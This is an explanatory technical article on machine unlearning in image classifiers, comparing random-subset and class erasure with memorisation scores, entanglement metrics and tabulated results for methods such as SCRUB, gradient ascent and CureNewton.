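Feldman also shows that the average memorisation score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. Averaged over the training set, the first probability is the training accuracy, and the second is the accuracy on examples left out of training, which test accuracy measures. In the FashionMNIST experiment, the original model scored 88.85% on the random subset and 87.84% on the test set, so the average memorisation score was only about 0.01.

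This also explains why Bui and colleagues needed such a large subset to see a clear change. By the rule above, forget accuracy should fall from 88.85% to the retrained model's test accuracy of 84.88%, or by 3.97 points. (The measured fall was 3.42 points, because the retrained model did slightly better on the forget set than on the test set.) The expected fall has two parts:

- 1.01 points are the original model's advantage on images it trained on, which is the effect of memorisation.
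- 2.96 points are the drop in test accuracy from training on 12,000 images instead of 60,000.

Erasing a random 1% instead would have almost eliminated the second part, leaving a change of about one point that run-to-run variation could easily obscure. Erasing 80% made the change visible, but about three quarters of it comes from having a weaker model and would appear just as much on images nobody had asked to remove.

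Random subsets are not always this easy. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorisation scores by training thousands of models on random 70% samples of a dataset. For each example, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Memorisation mattered little on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and they attribute this to its low variety and many examples per class. On ImageNet, about 32% of the examples had scores of at least 0.3.

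The length of training matters too. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes over the data, deliberately overfitting it. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 92.7% on the test images. Erasing a small random subset from that model should lower forget accuracy by about seven points, so leaving the model unchanged would visibly fail.

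Memorisation scores cannot predict the effect of class erasure, because they measure the effect of removing one example at a time. A typical T-shirt has a low score, since the model learns the same thing from thousands of other T-shirts. Removing all 6,000 together lowers accuracy on them from 86% to zero. Class erasure removes all the examples that supported one another through what Triantafillou and colleagues call *cross-influence*, the effect of one training example on the model's predictions for another.

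### When forgetting goes too far

After a random subset is erased, the model's accuracy on that subset should match a retrained model's, which is 85% here, rather than be as low as possible. A model that got every image in the subset wrong would miss that target by 85 points. Such errors can also reveal which examples were erased, as the earlier case of the withdrawn photographs showed.

High error on the forget set doesn't even show that the model has moved in the right direction. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) studies models that estimate people's engagement from video clips, where the operator wants to remove everyone whose data harms the model. An update can easily ruin predictions for those people without bringing the model closer to one trained on the remaining data, so the paper judges an update by how close the result is to a retrained model. *Position* (2026) applies the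 same reasoning to the capabilities of language models, arguing that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference model has.

Matching the retrained model's average accuracy on the forgotten images is not enough either. Suppose a retrained model labels 85 of 100 forgotten images correctly, all of them typical, and gets 15 odd ones wrong. An unlearned model could also score 85 by labelling the 15 odd images correctly and getting 15 typical ones wrong. It would have kept the memorised examples and lost accuracy on images that a model can label correctly from the retained data alone.

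An operator who wants to avoid retraining has to estimate the target another way. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) trains the model to make predictions on the forget set that resemble the original model's predictions on held-out data. This approximation is sensible for a small random subset. For the 80% subset of FashionMNIST, the estimate would be about three points too high, since the original model's test accuracy was 87.84% and the retrained model's was 84.88%. For class erasure, held-out T-shirts would give a poor estimate because the original model still recognises them, but the operator already knows that the target is zero.

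Maximal error is still the right goal for removing biases, as Kurmanji and colleagues argue. In the earlier hiring classifier example, retraining without some of the prejudiced rejections might not help, because the model could learn the same prejudice from similar decisions that remain.

Triantafillou and colleagues would treat this as a separate problem. They call removing particular examples *untraining*, and reserve *unlearning* for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. If S is the forget set and S_full contains every training example of the behaviour, the reference for untraining is A(D \ S) and the reference for unlearning is A(D \ S_full). If S is a random tenth of the T-shirts, the model should still recognise T-shirts after untraining but not after unlearning. In class erasure S contains every example, so the two goals are the same. Testing a method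 only on class erasure therefore cannot show which of the two it achieves.

Successfully unlearning mislabelled data can raise test accuracy. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, describe a task with two easily separable classes in which half the examples of each class carry the other's label. A powerful network can memorise all the labels and still score only about 50% on test data. A model retrained without the mislabelled half should do much better, and a good unlearning method should match that improvement.

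### Is a retrained model the right standard?

The targets above assume that resembling a retrained model is evidence of forgetting. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this resemblance is not sufficient evidence, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Kurmanji and colleagues cite this theoretical result when they define forgetting by its purpose instead.

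The argument starts from the fact that each training step depends only on the average gradient of a mini-batch. If two examples have gradients of 2 and 4, their average is 3. Two other examples with gradients of 1 and 5 have the same average, so they would move the weight by the same amount. A dishonest operator can exploit this as follows:

1. The operator keeps a log of the original training, with the weights and the mini-batch at each step.
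2. Wherever a mini-batch contains the example to be removed, the operator looks for a replacement without it that gives nearly the same average gradient.
3. The operator presents the altered log as proof that the model never used the example. The weights haven't changed at all.

Thudi and colleagues call this *forging* and report that it works on standard models and datasets, within a small error at each step. They argue that comparing distributions of models doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can also adjust how often each replacement batch appears. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that an outside auditor must be able to check that the operator ran it.

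Later work suggests that forging is much harder in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing attacks don't match the original gradients closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect them. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculated how rare suitable replacements are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of points whose gradients lie within ε of the target shrinks at least in proportion to ε. For more general models, under mild assumptions, it shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input dimensions and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 10, that factor is one ten-billionth. A forger would need highly unusual data, which an auditor could look for.

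These replies concern whether a forger would get caught. They don't refute the logical point that weights alone cannot prove which data produced them. For example, swapping a training example for its exact duplicate doesn't change the weights. But if a duplicate of an erased example stays in the retain set, the retrained model would also be nearly unchanged, so there is little to forget.

Forging is also a weaker objection for class erasure. The last layer of a classifier usually adds a constant to each label's score. Under plain gradient descent, retained images can only lower the constant for "T-shirt", so no mini-batch of them can reproduce a step in which T-shirt images raised it. Dixit and colleagues note that operators are especially tempted to forge when erasing a class or cluster, because honest retraining may produce a very different model. To forge a class erasure, an operator would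 need data from outside the retain set.

Goel and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that matching a particular retrained model is unnecessary. A network with random starting weights contains no information about the forget set, but it is nothing like the retrained model. In a ten-class task, such networks would label about 10% of images correctly on average, which is far too low for the random-subset target and too high for the class target of zero. A less extreme example is a model trained on the retain set with a different learning rate. It has never used the forget set either, but it may behave differently from the retrained model.

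They also prove that two networks can have nearly identical weights and test error but differ greatly in fairness and in their resistance to inputs designed to fool them. An unlearned model could therefore pass the usual comparisons and still have a harmful property that it learned from the forget set.

One answer to the objection about a particular model is to use many retrained models. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten models on CIFAR-10 without one class, each from a different random start, and measured how much such models normally differ. They scored the similarity of the networks' internal representations, with 1 meaning the same geometry. On the erased class, another retrained model had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten, while the original model had 0.58. One unlearned model had a similarity of only 0.60, even though it reached zero forget accuracy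 and 97.4% retain accuracy. Class erasure requires zero forget accuracy, but reaching it doesn't show that the network's internals match those of a retrained model.

Ten random starts allow for chance, but all ten models used the same training procedure, so a model trained differently could fall outside their range even if it never used the forgotten data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) tests unlearning without a retrained model, by requiring the outputs to be statistically independent of the information to be removed, a condition an auditor can check. It proves that this condition, combined with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

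The choice of training procedure matters more for random subsets than for classes. Any model competently trained without T-shirts will have zero accuracy on them. The 85% target for the random subset is specific to one small network trained in one way on 12,000 images, and a better network would have a higher target. *Position* recommends that researchers state which reference model they used and, ideally, retrain it with the same settings as the original model. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a forget accuracy of 85% is too high, too low or right.

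## Which is harder to erase, a random subset or a class?

Erasing a class usually requires a larger change to the model than erasing a random subset, but erasing a random subset must affect the forgotten examples without affecting very similar ones that are kept. Which task a paper finds harder depends largely on whether its measurements reflect the size of the change or the difficulty of separating similar examples.

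### The case that random subsets are harder

He and colleagues say that erasing a random subset is more challenging than erasing a sub-class or a whole class, because the forgotten examples have no connection with one another and are closely intertwined with the retained data. A method that erases T-shirts can act on whatever T-shirts have in common, but a random tenth of the images has no common feature that distinguishes it from the rest.

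Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, similarly consider class erasure the simpler task because the forget and retain sets overlap less. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning, which trains the original model further on the retain set. They erased the trucks from a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the fine-tuned model never used the label "truck". It labelled 70.3% of the forgotten trucks as cars, 12.4% as aeroplanes and 13.1% as ships, compared with 69.3%, 13.5% and 12.6% for a retrained model.

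But fine-tuning does not always work this well. In experiments by Kurmanji and colleagues, the model still labelled every image of the erased class correctly after ten passes over the retain set. In experiments by Bui and colleagues, accuracy on the erased T-shirts fell only from 86.0% to 84.7%. A likely reason is that training on a retained image lowers the score for "truck" only in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that label. A model that already fits its retained images gives them almost no chance of being trucks, so gentle fine-tuning changes little. A higher learning rate might disturb the weights enough to remove the class.

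Kurmanji and colleagues make the broadest claim. They report that, for every method they compared, removing 100 images of one class was harder than removing the whole class. Neither task is random-subset erasure. The table gives the forget error (the share of the forget set that the model mislabels) for one of their two network designs. NegGrad+ fine-tunes on the retain set while raising the loss on the forget set, EU-k retrains only the last layers from scratch, and Fisher forgetting adds noise to selected weights.

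| Method | CIFAR-10, whole class | CIFAR-10, 100 images | Lacuna-10 faces, whole class | Lacuna-10 faces, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100% | 29.7% | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fisher forgetting | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 91.3% | 53.7% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| EU-k | 98.8% | 23.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 70.3% | 100% | 4.7% |

The claim rests on a comparison that treats higher forget error as better, because the purpose was to remove biases. The 100 images look harder to erase by that measure, but much of the apparent difficulty is correct generalisation. The retrained model also classifies most of them correctly, because thousands of similar images remain in its training data.

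Measured against the retrained model, the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's forget error matches the retrained model's exactly for the class but is 41 points higher for the 100 images, while fine-tuning is off by 100 points for the class and 30 for the 100 images. On the faces, every method in the table comes within 12 points of the retrained model for the 100 photographs, but EU-k and NegGrad+ are off by 96 and 85 points for the class. Even this comparison is not quite fair to SCRUB, because Kurmanji and colleagues had tuned it to produce a high forget error.

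### Measuring entanglement

Zhao and colleagues turned the idea of intertwined data into a number. They describe each training example by its embedding φ, the list of values that the original network computes just before its final layer. Let μ_R be the average embedding of the retain set R, μ_S that of the forget set S, and μ that of all the training data. Their Entanglement Score is

ES = [mean of (φ − μ_R)² over R + mean of (φ − μ_S)² over S] / [½((μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²)]

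The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. A high score means that both sets are spread out and have nearly the same centre.

Suppose four examples have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, 1, 9 and 11. They form two clusters, and their overall mean is 5. If the forget set is the cluster {9, 11}, its mean is 10 and the retain set's mean is 0. Each set has a variance of 1, so the numerator is 2. The denominator is ½(25 + 25) = 25, and the score is 2/25 = 0.08.

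Suppose the forget set is instead the mixed pair {−1, 9}. Its mean is 4, and the mean of the remaining pair {1, 11} is 6. Both variances are 25, so the numerator is 50, and the denominator is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The score is therefore 50, more than 600 times the previous score, even though the four points and the batch size are the same.

The formula can also give very different scores for erasing a class and erasing a random subset. If a network has grouped ten classes of equal size into tight, equidistant clusters, erasing one class scores about 2. For a random subset of m examples, the two centres differ only by chance. If σ² is the variance of all the embeddings and the subset is a small part of the data, the numerator is about 2σ² and the denominator about σ²/2m, so the score is about 4m. A random 3,000 of 45,000 images would score roughly 13,000.

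A weakness of the score is that it grows with the size of the forget set. By the same rule, 30 random images would score about 120, yet it is hard to see why they should be a hundred times less entangled with the rest than 3,000 random images. The score is therefore most useful for comparing forget sets of the same size, which is how Zhao and colleagues use it.

### What the experiments found

To compare methods, Zhao and colleagues combine three accuracies into one "tug-of-war" score, ToW. If Δ_S, Δ_R and Δ_T are the absolute differences between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, then

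ToW = (1 − Δ_S) · (1 − Δ_R) · (1 − Δ_T)

A model scores 1 if it matches the retrained model on all three measures. If it is off by 5 points on the forget set and by 1 point on each of the other two, its score is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.93. A gap of a given size lowers the score equally whether the model forgot too much or too little.

For the entanglement experiment, the researchers sorted the training images by how far their embeddings were from the overall mean. The 3,000 most distant images became the low-entanglement forget set, and groups further down the list became the medium and high sets. On CIFAR-10, the three sets had Entanglement Scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The researchers then ran a range of unlearning methods on each set, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

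Every method did worse on the high set than on the low one. The drop was largest for methods that train the model on false labels for the forget set, such as SalUn. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a forgotten image and a retained image have nearly the same embedding, teaching the model a wrong label for the forgotten one also changes its answer for the retained one.

This supports the idea that entanglement matters, but the more entangled sets were also more memorised. On CIFAR-10 the average memorisation score rose from 0.08 in the low set to 0.13 in the medium set and 0.39 in the high set, so for most methods the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The exception is the relabelling methods, which do better on memorised examples, so memorisation cannot explain why they did worse on the more entangled sets. The experiment also did not directly test a class or a random subset. Its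 three sets had entanglement scores between those estimated above for a tidy class (2) and a random subset (13,000).

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues chose 3,000 images with the lowest memorisation scores, 3,000 with scores nearest 0.5, and 3,000 with the highest. Most methods did best on the least memorised images, where even the original model scored well without any unlearning. The relabelling methods did best on the most memorised images. They sharply lowered forget accuracy, which suits memorised images that a retrained model would get wrong, but not typical ones that it would get right.

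On CIFAR-10, the least memorised set had an Entanglement Score of about 21,000 and the most memorised set about 15,000, so the set that was easier to erase was, if anything, more entangled. Entanglement makes it hard to confine a change to the forget set, but this matters little when the model needs almost no change.

### Splitting a batch into similar parts

A real batch may contain both kinds of example, and no single method suits them all. The remedy of Zhao and colleagues, the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM), has two steps:

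1. Divide the forget set into groups of similar examples, for instance by memorisation score.
2. Unlearn the groups one after another, choosing a suitable method for each. Groups still waiting for removal count as retained data until their turn.

They tested it on a forget set of 3,000 images, divided equally among low, medium and high memorisation. As a control, they also split the same images into three random groups. The table shows ToW on CIFAR-10.

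| Method | All at once | Three random groups | Three groups by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Grouping the images by memorisation helped all three methods, whereas splitting them at random helped none and clearly harmed two. The best result, 0.965, came from doing nothing to the least memorised images, using fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorised.

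SalUn improved partly because of the order of the steps. It forgot too much of the low-memorisation group in the first step, but training on other data in the later steps largely reversed this.

The gains will probably be smaller in practice. Zhao and colleagues built their forget set from equal thirds, but they note that the vast majority of training examples have low memorisation. They also adjusted the settings at each step to match the accuracy of a retrained model, which an operator trying to avoid retraining would not have. Fine-tuning three times also takes more compute than fine-tuning once.

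Memorisation scores are also slow to compute, but a faster substitute worked about as well in tests. It averages the probability the model gave an example's correct label throughout training. A low average suggests an unusual example that the model had to memorise.

### Why erasing a class moves the model further

The argument for the opposite answer is based on how the weights change. As shown earlier, T-shirts raise the model's "T-shirt" score during training and all other images lower it. Once training has settled, their opposing effects on the constant that the last layer adds to this score cancel out.

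Suppose the model gives FashionMNIST's 6,000 T-shirts an average probability of 0.85 for their label. Each T-shirt image pushes the T-shirt score up by the missing 0.15 on average, or 900 in total, and the other 54,000 images together push it down by 900. Erasing a random tenth of the data removes about 90 from each side, so the remaining 810 still balance. Erasing the T-shirts removes all of the upward push and leaves the downward 900. Unless training penalizes large weights, the score then has no new balance point and keeps falling as long as training continues.

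This is a problem for methods that predict the retrained weights from the shape of the loss around the original ones. Bui and colleagues explain that Newton's method, which fits a quadratic curve to the loss, is accurate only near the original weights and may fail to converge when the erased data are as influential as a whole class. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that several earlier methods perform poorly because they assume the new solution is close to the old one. They also mention a certified method with a "deletion budget" that class unlearning may exceed.

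Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, adapt a theorem that shows how such errors grow with the size of the forget set. They estimate how deleting a forget set S affects test loss by adding up the approximate effects of deleting each member. If the training set has n examples and the loss is well behaved, the effect typically grows in proportion to |S|/n, while the error of the estimate is at most a constant times (|S|/n)². The error bound is therefore ten times as large relative to the effect when S is a tenth of the data as when it is a hundredth.

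The theorem covers only small forget sets. Its bound depends only on their size, so it is the same for a random tenth of the data and a class of that size. The T-shirt example suggests that the actual error would be larger for the class.

The clearest measurement of the extra distance comes from CureNewton, the method that Bui and colleagues propose. It adds to the quadratic curve a penalty that grows with the cube of the distance moved. For a single weight with gradient g and curvature h, the resulting step s satisfies

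s = −g / (h + L|s|)

where L is a positive constant. The extra term L|s| is called damping, and it prevents a division by zero when the curvature is zero, as it often is in neural networks. With h = 0 and L = 1, a gradient of −1 gives a step of 1, and a gradient of −4 gives a step of 2. The method finds the right damping by adjusting a factor α until it equals the length of the step, so α records how far the weights move.

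Bui and colleagues erased one class of FashionMNIST over several rounds, removing a random part of the class each time, and tracked α. It fell from round to round, then jumped in the last one, when the final images of the class were erased. These images were of the same kind as the earlier ones, but no others of their class remained. Bui and colleagues attribute the jump to a large shift in the model's decision boundary, the dividing line between its answers.

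The finding has limits. The factor α measures how far CureNewton moved the weights, which may differ from the distance to a retrained model. The experiment also compares the last part of a class with earlier parts of the same class, not with a random subset of all the data.

### Two senses of difficulty

Both arguments can be right, because a task can require a large change that is easy to confine to the forget set, or a small change that is hard to confine. ToW can show the difference if we also compute it for the original model, before any unlearning. The scores below are calculated from the accuracies that Bui and colleagues report for FashionMNIST. "Random labels" trains the model on false labels for the forget set, and "gradient ascent" raises the loss on that set.

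| Method | Random 80% | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Random labels | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CureNewton | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The unchanged model scores 0.92 on the random subset and 0.13 on the class, even though the random subset is eight times as large. Class erasure is therefore far harder when measured by how far the model starts from the goal. Judged by final scores, it was also harder for every method in the table except SCRUB.

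The results look different if we compare the share of the initial shortfall that each method removed. SCRUB removed about 97% of it for the class but only about a quarter for the random subset. CureNewton removed about 93% for the class and 74% for the random subset. The percentages for the random subset are rough, because its initial shortfall is only 0.08 and accuracies vary by up to about a point between runs.

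Khalil and colleagues' truck experiment gives a similar result. They compared how often each model labelled the forgotten trucks as trucks, cars, aeroplanes and ships. The fine-tuned model differed from the retrained one by an average of 0.65 percentage points after erasing the class and 0.32 after erasing a random tenth, so by this measure it came closer to retraining with the random subset.

But the random subset also started much closer. If the original model labelled all its training trucks correctly, its average difference was about 49 points for the class and just over 1 point for the random subset. Fine-tuning therefore removed about 99% of the difference for the class and 72% for the random subset. Khalil and colleagues are right that the class responded more completely, although their raw differences seem to show the opposite.

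Both kinds of difficulty matter when choosing a method. A method that makes only small adjustments may leave most of what the model learned about a class in place, while a forceful method applied to a random subset can easily leave the model in a worse state than if nothing had been unlearned.

### Worst-case forget sets

The distinction helps explain some results that seem to contradict the general pattern. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, argue that results on random subsets vary too much from one draw to the next and can miss the hardest cases. They search for the worst-case forget set of a given size by alternating between unlearning the current set and changing which examples are in it, so that the unlearned model does as well as possible on them. The search ends with the examples that are hardest to make a model get wrong.

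On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without a random tenth of the images mislabelled 5.28% of the removed images, while a model retrained without the worst-case tenth mislabelled none of those removed. The second model's test accuracy was slightly higher, at 94.66% against 94.38%.

These images are redundant. Fan and colleagues found that a model trained on the rest of the data performed about as well as models trained on subsets chosen by specialised data-selection methods. In a collection of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, the worst-case set contained many blonde women, a common and easily learned combination in those data. A requester who wanted to damage the model, as in Cianfarani and Cohen's experiments, would withdraw the opposite kind of example.

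The worst-case set is therefore the worst only if the operator wants the model to fail on it, since matching a retrained model requires almost no change. The table shows how far several methods were from the retrained model, averaged over forget error, retain accuracy, test accuracy and membership inference attack results. CF-k fine-tunes only the last layers, and boundary shrinking is a relabelling method.

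| Method | Random tenth | Worst-case tenth |
|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 4.36 points | 0.08 points |
| SCRUB | 9.91 points | 0.82 points |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 points | 1.37 points |
| SalUn | 1.89 points | 24.51 points |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 points | 37.22 points |

CF-k does best on the worst-case set, probably because it barely changes the model. The relabelling methods do badly because they force a change that retraining would not make. After SalUn, the attack classified 96% of the worst-case images as unused in training. It classified none of them as unused for the retrained model, even though that model had not been trained on them. An operator who relied on the attack alone would think that SalUn had erased the images more thoroughly than retraining.

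### Classes that resemble their neighbours

Erasing a class without affecting the others is harder when another class looks similar. In the earlier example with four points, suppose the second cluster is {2, 4} instead of {9, 11}. The variances are still 1, but the means are only 3 apart, and the score for forgetting that cluster rises from 0.08 to 0.89. The distance argument still applies, since a retrained model would never predict the erased label.

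Trucks and cars are similar classes, as the retrained model's predictions show. Fine-tuning still came close to the retrained model when erasing trucks, so similarity between two classes does not necessarily make erasure hard. Fan and colleagues extended their search from single images to whole ImageNet classes, which would let researchers test especially difficult classes.

The problem is more serious when the neighbours keep the same label, as in sub-class erasure. If sharks are erased but other fish are kept, a retrained model may still label many sharks "fish", and a method that treats the sharks like a whole class will forget too much. For a sub-class called "Vehicle2", He and colleagues report that an earlier method's forget accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 39.44 percentage points. Their method, which blends each forgotten image with retained images and uses the retained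 images' labels, reduced the gap to 1.72 points. A sub-class is a compact group, like a class, but the retrained model's behaviour on it can be closer to its behaviour on a random subset.

### Examples that need little unlearning

Kleiman and colleagues ask whether an operator can skip some of the forget set. They estimate the influence of each training example, meaning how much the model's predictions depend on having trained on it, and drop the least influential examples from the forget set before running an unlearning method. They test this with the three highest-ranked methods from a 2023 unlearning competition.

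Leaving such examples out of both the forget and the retain set cut the running time by up to about half, with little change in accuracy. For whole classes of CIFAR-10, shortening only the forget set cut the average time by 14%, from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds, and forget accuracy stayed at zero. One would expect this of a compact group, because unlearning most of the truck images also removes the model's ability to recognise the skipped ones.

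Estimating influence can take more time than it saves. The slowest method took about 25,500 seconds, or seven hours, for CIFAR-10 on one H100, a high-end AI processor. At 20 seconds saved per class, recovering that time on similar hardware would take well over a thousand class erasures, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. A faster method uses gradients recorded during the original training and adds almost no computation, but it requires the operator to have kept those records.

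Removing many examples together can reduce accuracy even when removing any one of them would not. When Kleiman and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models without the least influential images, they could remove about 2,000 with minimal effect on the model's accuracy on those images, whichever estimate of influence they tried. With the best estimate, they could remove about 5,000 before accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, they could remove fewer images before performance suffered.

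Each CIFAR-10 class also has 5,000 training images. Many trucks are among the least influential images in the dataset, yet a model retrained without all 5,000 trucks labels none of them correctly.

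## How do unlearning methods work on each kind of batch?

Most methods for neural networks start from the original weights and combine training steps that preserve the model's accuracy on the retain set with steps that change its outputs on the forget set. The two kinds of step mostly affect different labels when the forget set is a class, but they affect the same labels when it is a random subset.

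The table shows nine methods' results from the FashionMNIST experiment that Bui and colleagues published in 2024. The column headings give the retrained model's accuracy in brackets, and the best result is the one closest to that accuracy.

| Method | Random 80%: forget (85.43) | Random 80%: retain (87.40) | Random 80%: test (84.88) | Class 0: forget (0) | Class 0: retain (91.20) | Class 0: test (81.29) |
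|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 89.35 | 89.46 | 88.34 | 84.69 | 90.11 | 88.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.69 | 84.65 | 83.84 | 7.13 | 72.69 | 65.54 |
| Random relabelling | 88.31 | 88.30 | 87.36 | 9.78 | 69.56 | 63.03 |
| SCRUB | 83.95 | 84.64 | 83.29 | 0.00 | 92.41 | 82.38 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 88.81 | 89.03 | 87.77 | 32.38 | 90.34 | 83.63 |
| Newton, pseudoinverse | 9.74 | 9.83 | 9.48 | 1.43 | 8.85 | 8.39 |
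| Newton, fixed damping | 8.47 | 8.77 | 8.88 | 0.52 | 10.07 | 9.28 |
| CureNewton | 86.07 | 86.38 | 85.19 | 1.37 | 88.65 | 79.15 |
| Stochastic CureNewton | 85.93 | 86.26 | 85.04 | 0.52 | 89.87 | 80.00 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. When a whole class is erased, retain accuracy for random relabelling and gradient ascent is unstable, with a standard deviation of about 17 points.

In the formulas below, w stands for the weights, η for the step size, and L_r and L_f for the average training loss on the retain and forget sets.

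### Fine-tuning on the retain set

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training without the forget set:

w ← w − η∇L_r(w)

This step does not act directly on the forgotten images. On the random subset, it raised forget accuracy from 88.85% to 89.35%, which is the wrong direction, presumably because more training on retained boots and bags also helps the model classify forgotten ones. It had little effect on the forgotten class because, as explained earlier, a model that already fits its retained images gets almost no signal to lower the "T-shirt" score.

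Fine-tuning erases more when it includes a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as ℓ1 sparsity. Each step pulls every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and the retained data do little to restore weights that mainly served the erased class. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this method on CIFAR-10 in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*. After they erased one class, forget accuracy was 0% and retain accuracy 99.9%. After they erased a random fifth of the images, forget accuracy was 91.9%, fairly close to the retrained model's 93.7%, but test accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 93.8% for the retrained model. The penalty weakens any weights that the retained data support only lightly, and when the erased subset is random, these include many that the model needs for unusual images.

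### Gradient ascent and NegGrad+

Gradient ascent reverses the training step on the forget set:

w ← w + η∇L_f(w)

Gradient ascent takes larger steps as the model gets worse on the data being erased, whereas ordinary training takes smaller steps as the model improves. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the loss is −log p, and each step lowers that label's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The loss has no upper limit at which the steps would stop, so the operator has to stop them in time.

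On the class, gradient ascent cut forget accuracy to 7.13% but also lowered retain accuracy by about 17 points. On the random subset, it made the model worse overall, lowering accuracy by about four points on the forget, retain and test sets alike. Its forget accuracy of 84.69% is still within a point of the target because the retrained model, which trains on a fifth of the data, is also weaker than the original.

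CureNewton's good result on the random subset has much the same explanation. The retrained model is about two points more accurate on retained images than on forgotten ones. The gap is 0.3 points after CureNewton, 0.7 after SCRUB and zero after gradient ascent, so none of these methods distinguished much between the two groups. Some of the retrained model's gap comes from fitting its 12,000 training images closely, which an unlearned model need not reproduce.

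NegGrad+ adds descent on the retain set to hold the model together. It minimises

βL_r(w) − (1 − β)L_f(w)

with β between 0 and 1. Kurmanji and colleagues used β = 0.9999 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and warn that with small values training quickly blows up.

They kept that value both for a class of 4,000 images and for 100 images of the class. Because the formula uses averages, the forget set as a whole had the same weight in both cases. But the forget error in the earlier comparison was much higher for the class than for the 100 images, probably because the other 3,900 images of the class were in the retain set and counteracted the forgetting. The error on the 100 images was still higher than after retraining, and the conflict between the two terms raised test error from 17.4% to 22.7%.

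### Random relabelling

Random relabelling gives each forgotten image a random new label and trains the model on these labels. Suppose the new label can be any of the ten, and the model gives a forgotten boot a probability of 0.91 for "boot" and 0.01 for each other label. Averaged over the random labels, a training step changes each score in proportion to 0.1 − p, so the "boot" score falls by 0.81 units and the other nine rise by 0.09 each. "Boot" remains the most probable label until all ten probabilities are equal. The model therefore loses confidence long before it changes its answer, which may be why forget accuracy on the random subset fell only from 88.85% to 88.31%.

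For an erased class, Bui and colleagues drew the new labels from the nine remaining classes. Training then pushes the probability of "T-shirt" towards zero and that of each other label towards one ninth, so another label eventually becomes more likely. Forget accuracy fell to 9.78%. But this also trains the model to give "boot" and "bag" the same probability as "shirt" for a picture of a T-shirt, and the training includes no retained images to correct the effect on similar clothes. Retain accuracy fell from 89.85% to 69.56%. SalUn, the relabelling method from the previous section, limits such damage by changing only the weights that most affect the forgetting objective.

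A related method, Bad-T, trains the model to imitate a deliberately bad teacher on the forget set. In tests by Kurmanji and colleagues, it forgot too much of a small batch and too little of a whole class. When they erased ten images of one CIFAR-100 class, Bad-T mislabelled 66% of them after one pass and 96% after ten, compared with 19% for a retrained model. When they erased all 400 training images of the class, Bad-T mislabelled 64% after one pass and 85% after ten, compared with 100% for a retrained model.

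### SCRUB's teacher and student

SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. For an image x, let p_j be the probability the teacher gives label j and q_j the student's. The distance between their outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

d(x) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

It is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives two labels 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5 each, it is about 0.37. SCRUB minimises

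α · (average d over the retain set) + γ · L_r − (average d over the forget set)

where α and γ are positive constants. The student should agree with the teacher about retained images, label them correctly, and disagree about forgotten ones. Training on all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues separated them:

1. Make one pass over the forget set, moving the student away from the teacher.
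2. Make one pass over the retain set, moving it back towards the teacher and the correct labels.
3. Alternate the two for a few rounds, then finish with passes over the retain set alone.

Leaving out the retain passes lowered accuracy on retained images. With too few forget passes, the forget error fell again. Without the final retain passes, the student never reached a good balance between forgetting and accuracy on retained images.

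Their settings also suggest that erasing a whole class takes fewer updates than erasing part of one. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they tuned SCRUB to make two passes over the class in mini-batches of 512, or about 16 updates. For 100 images of the class, they used five passes in mini-batches of 16, or about 35 updates. The images of a class all push the weights in a similar direction, and when the whole class is erased, there are no retained images of it to counteract them.

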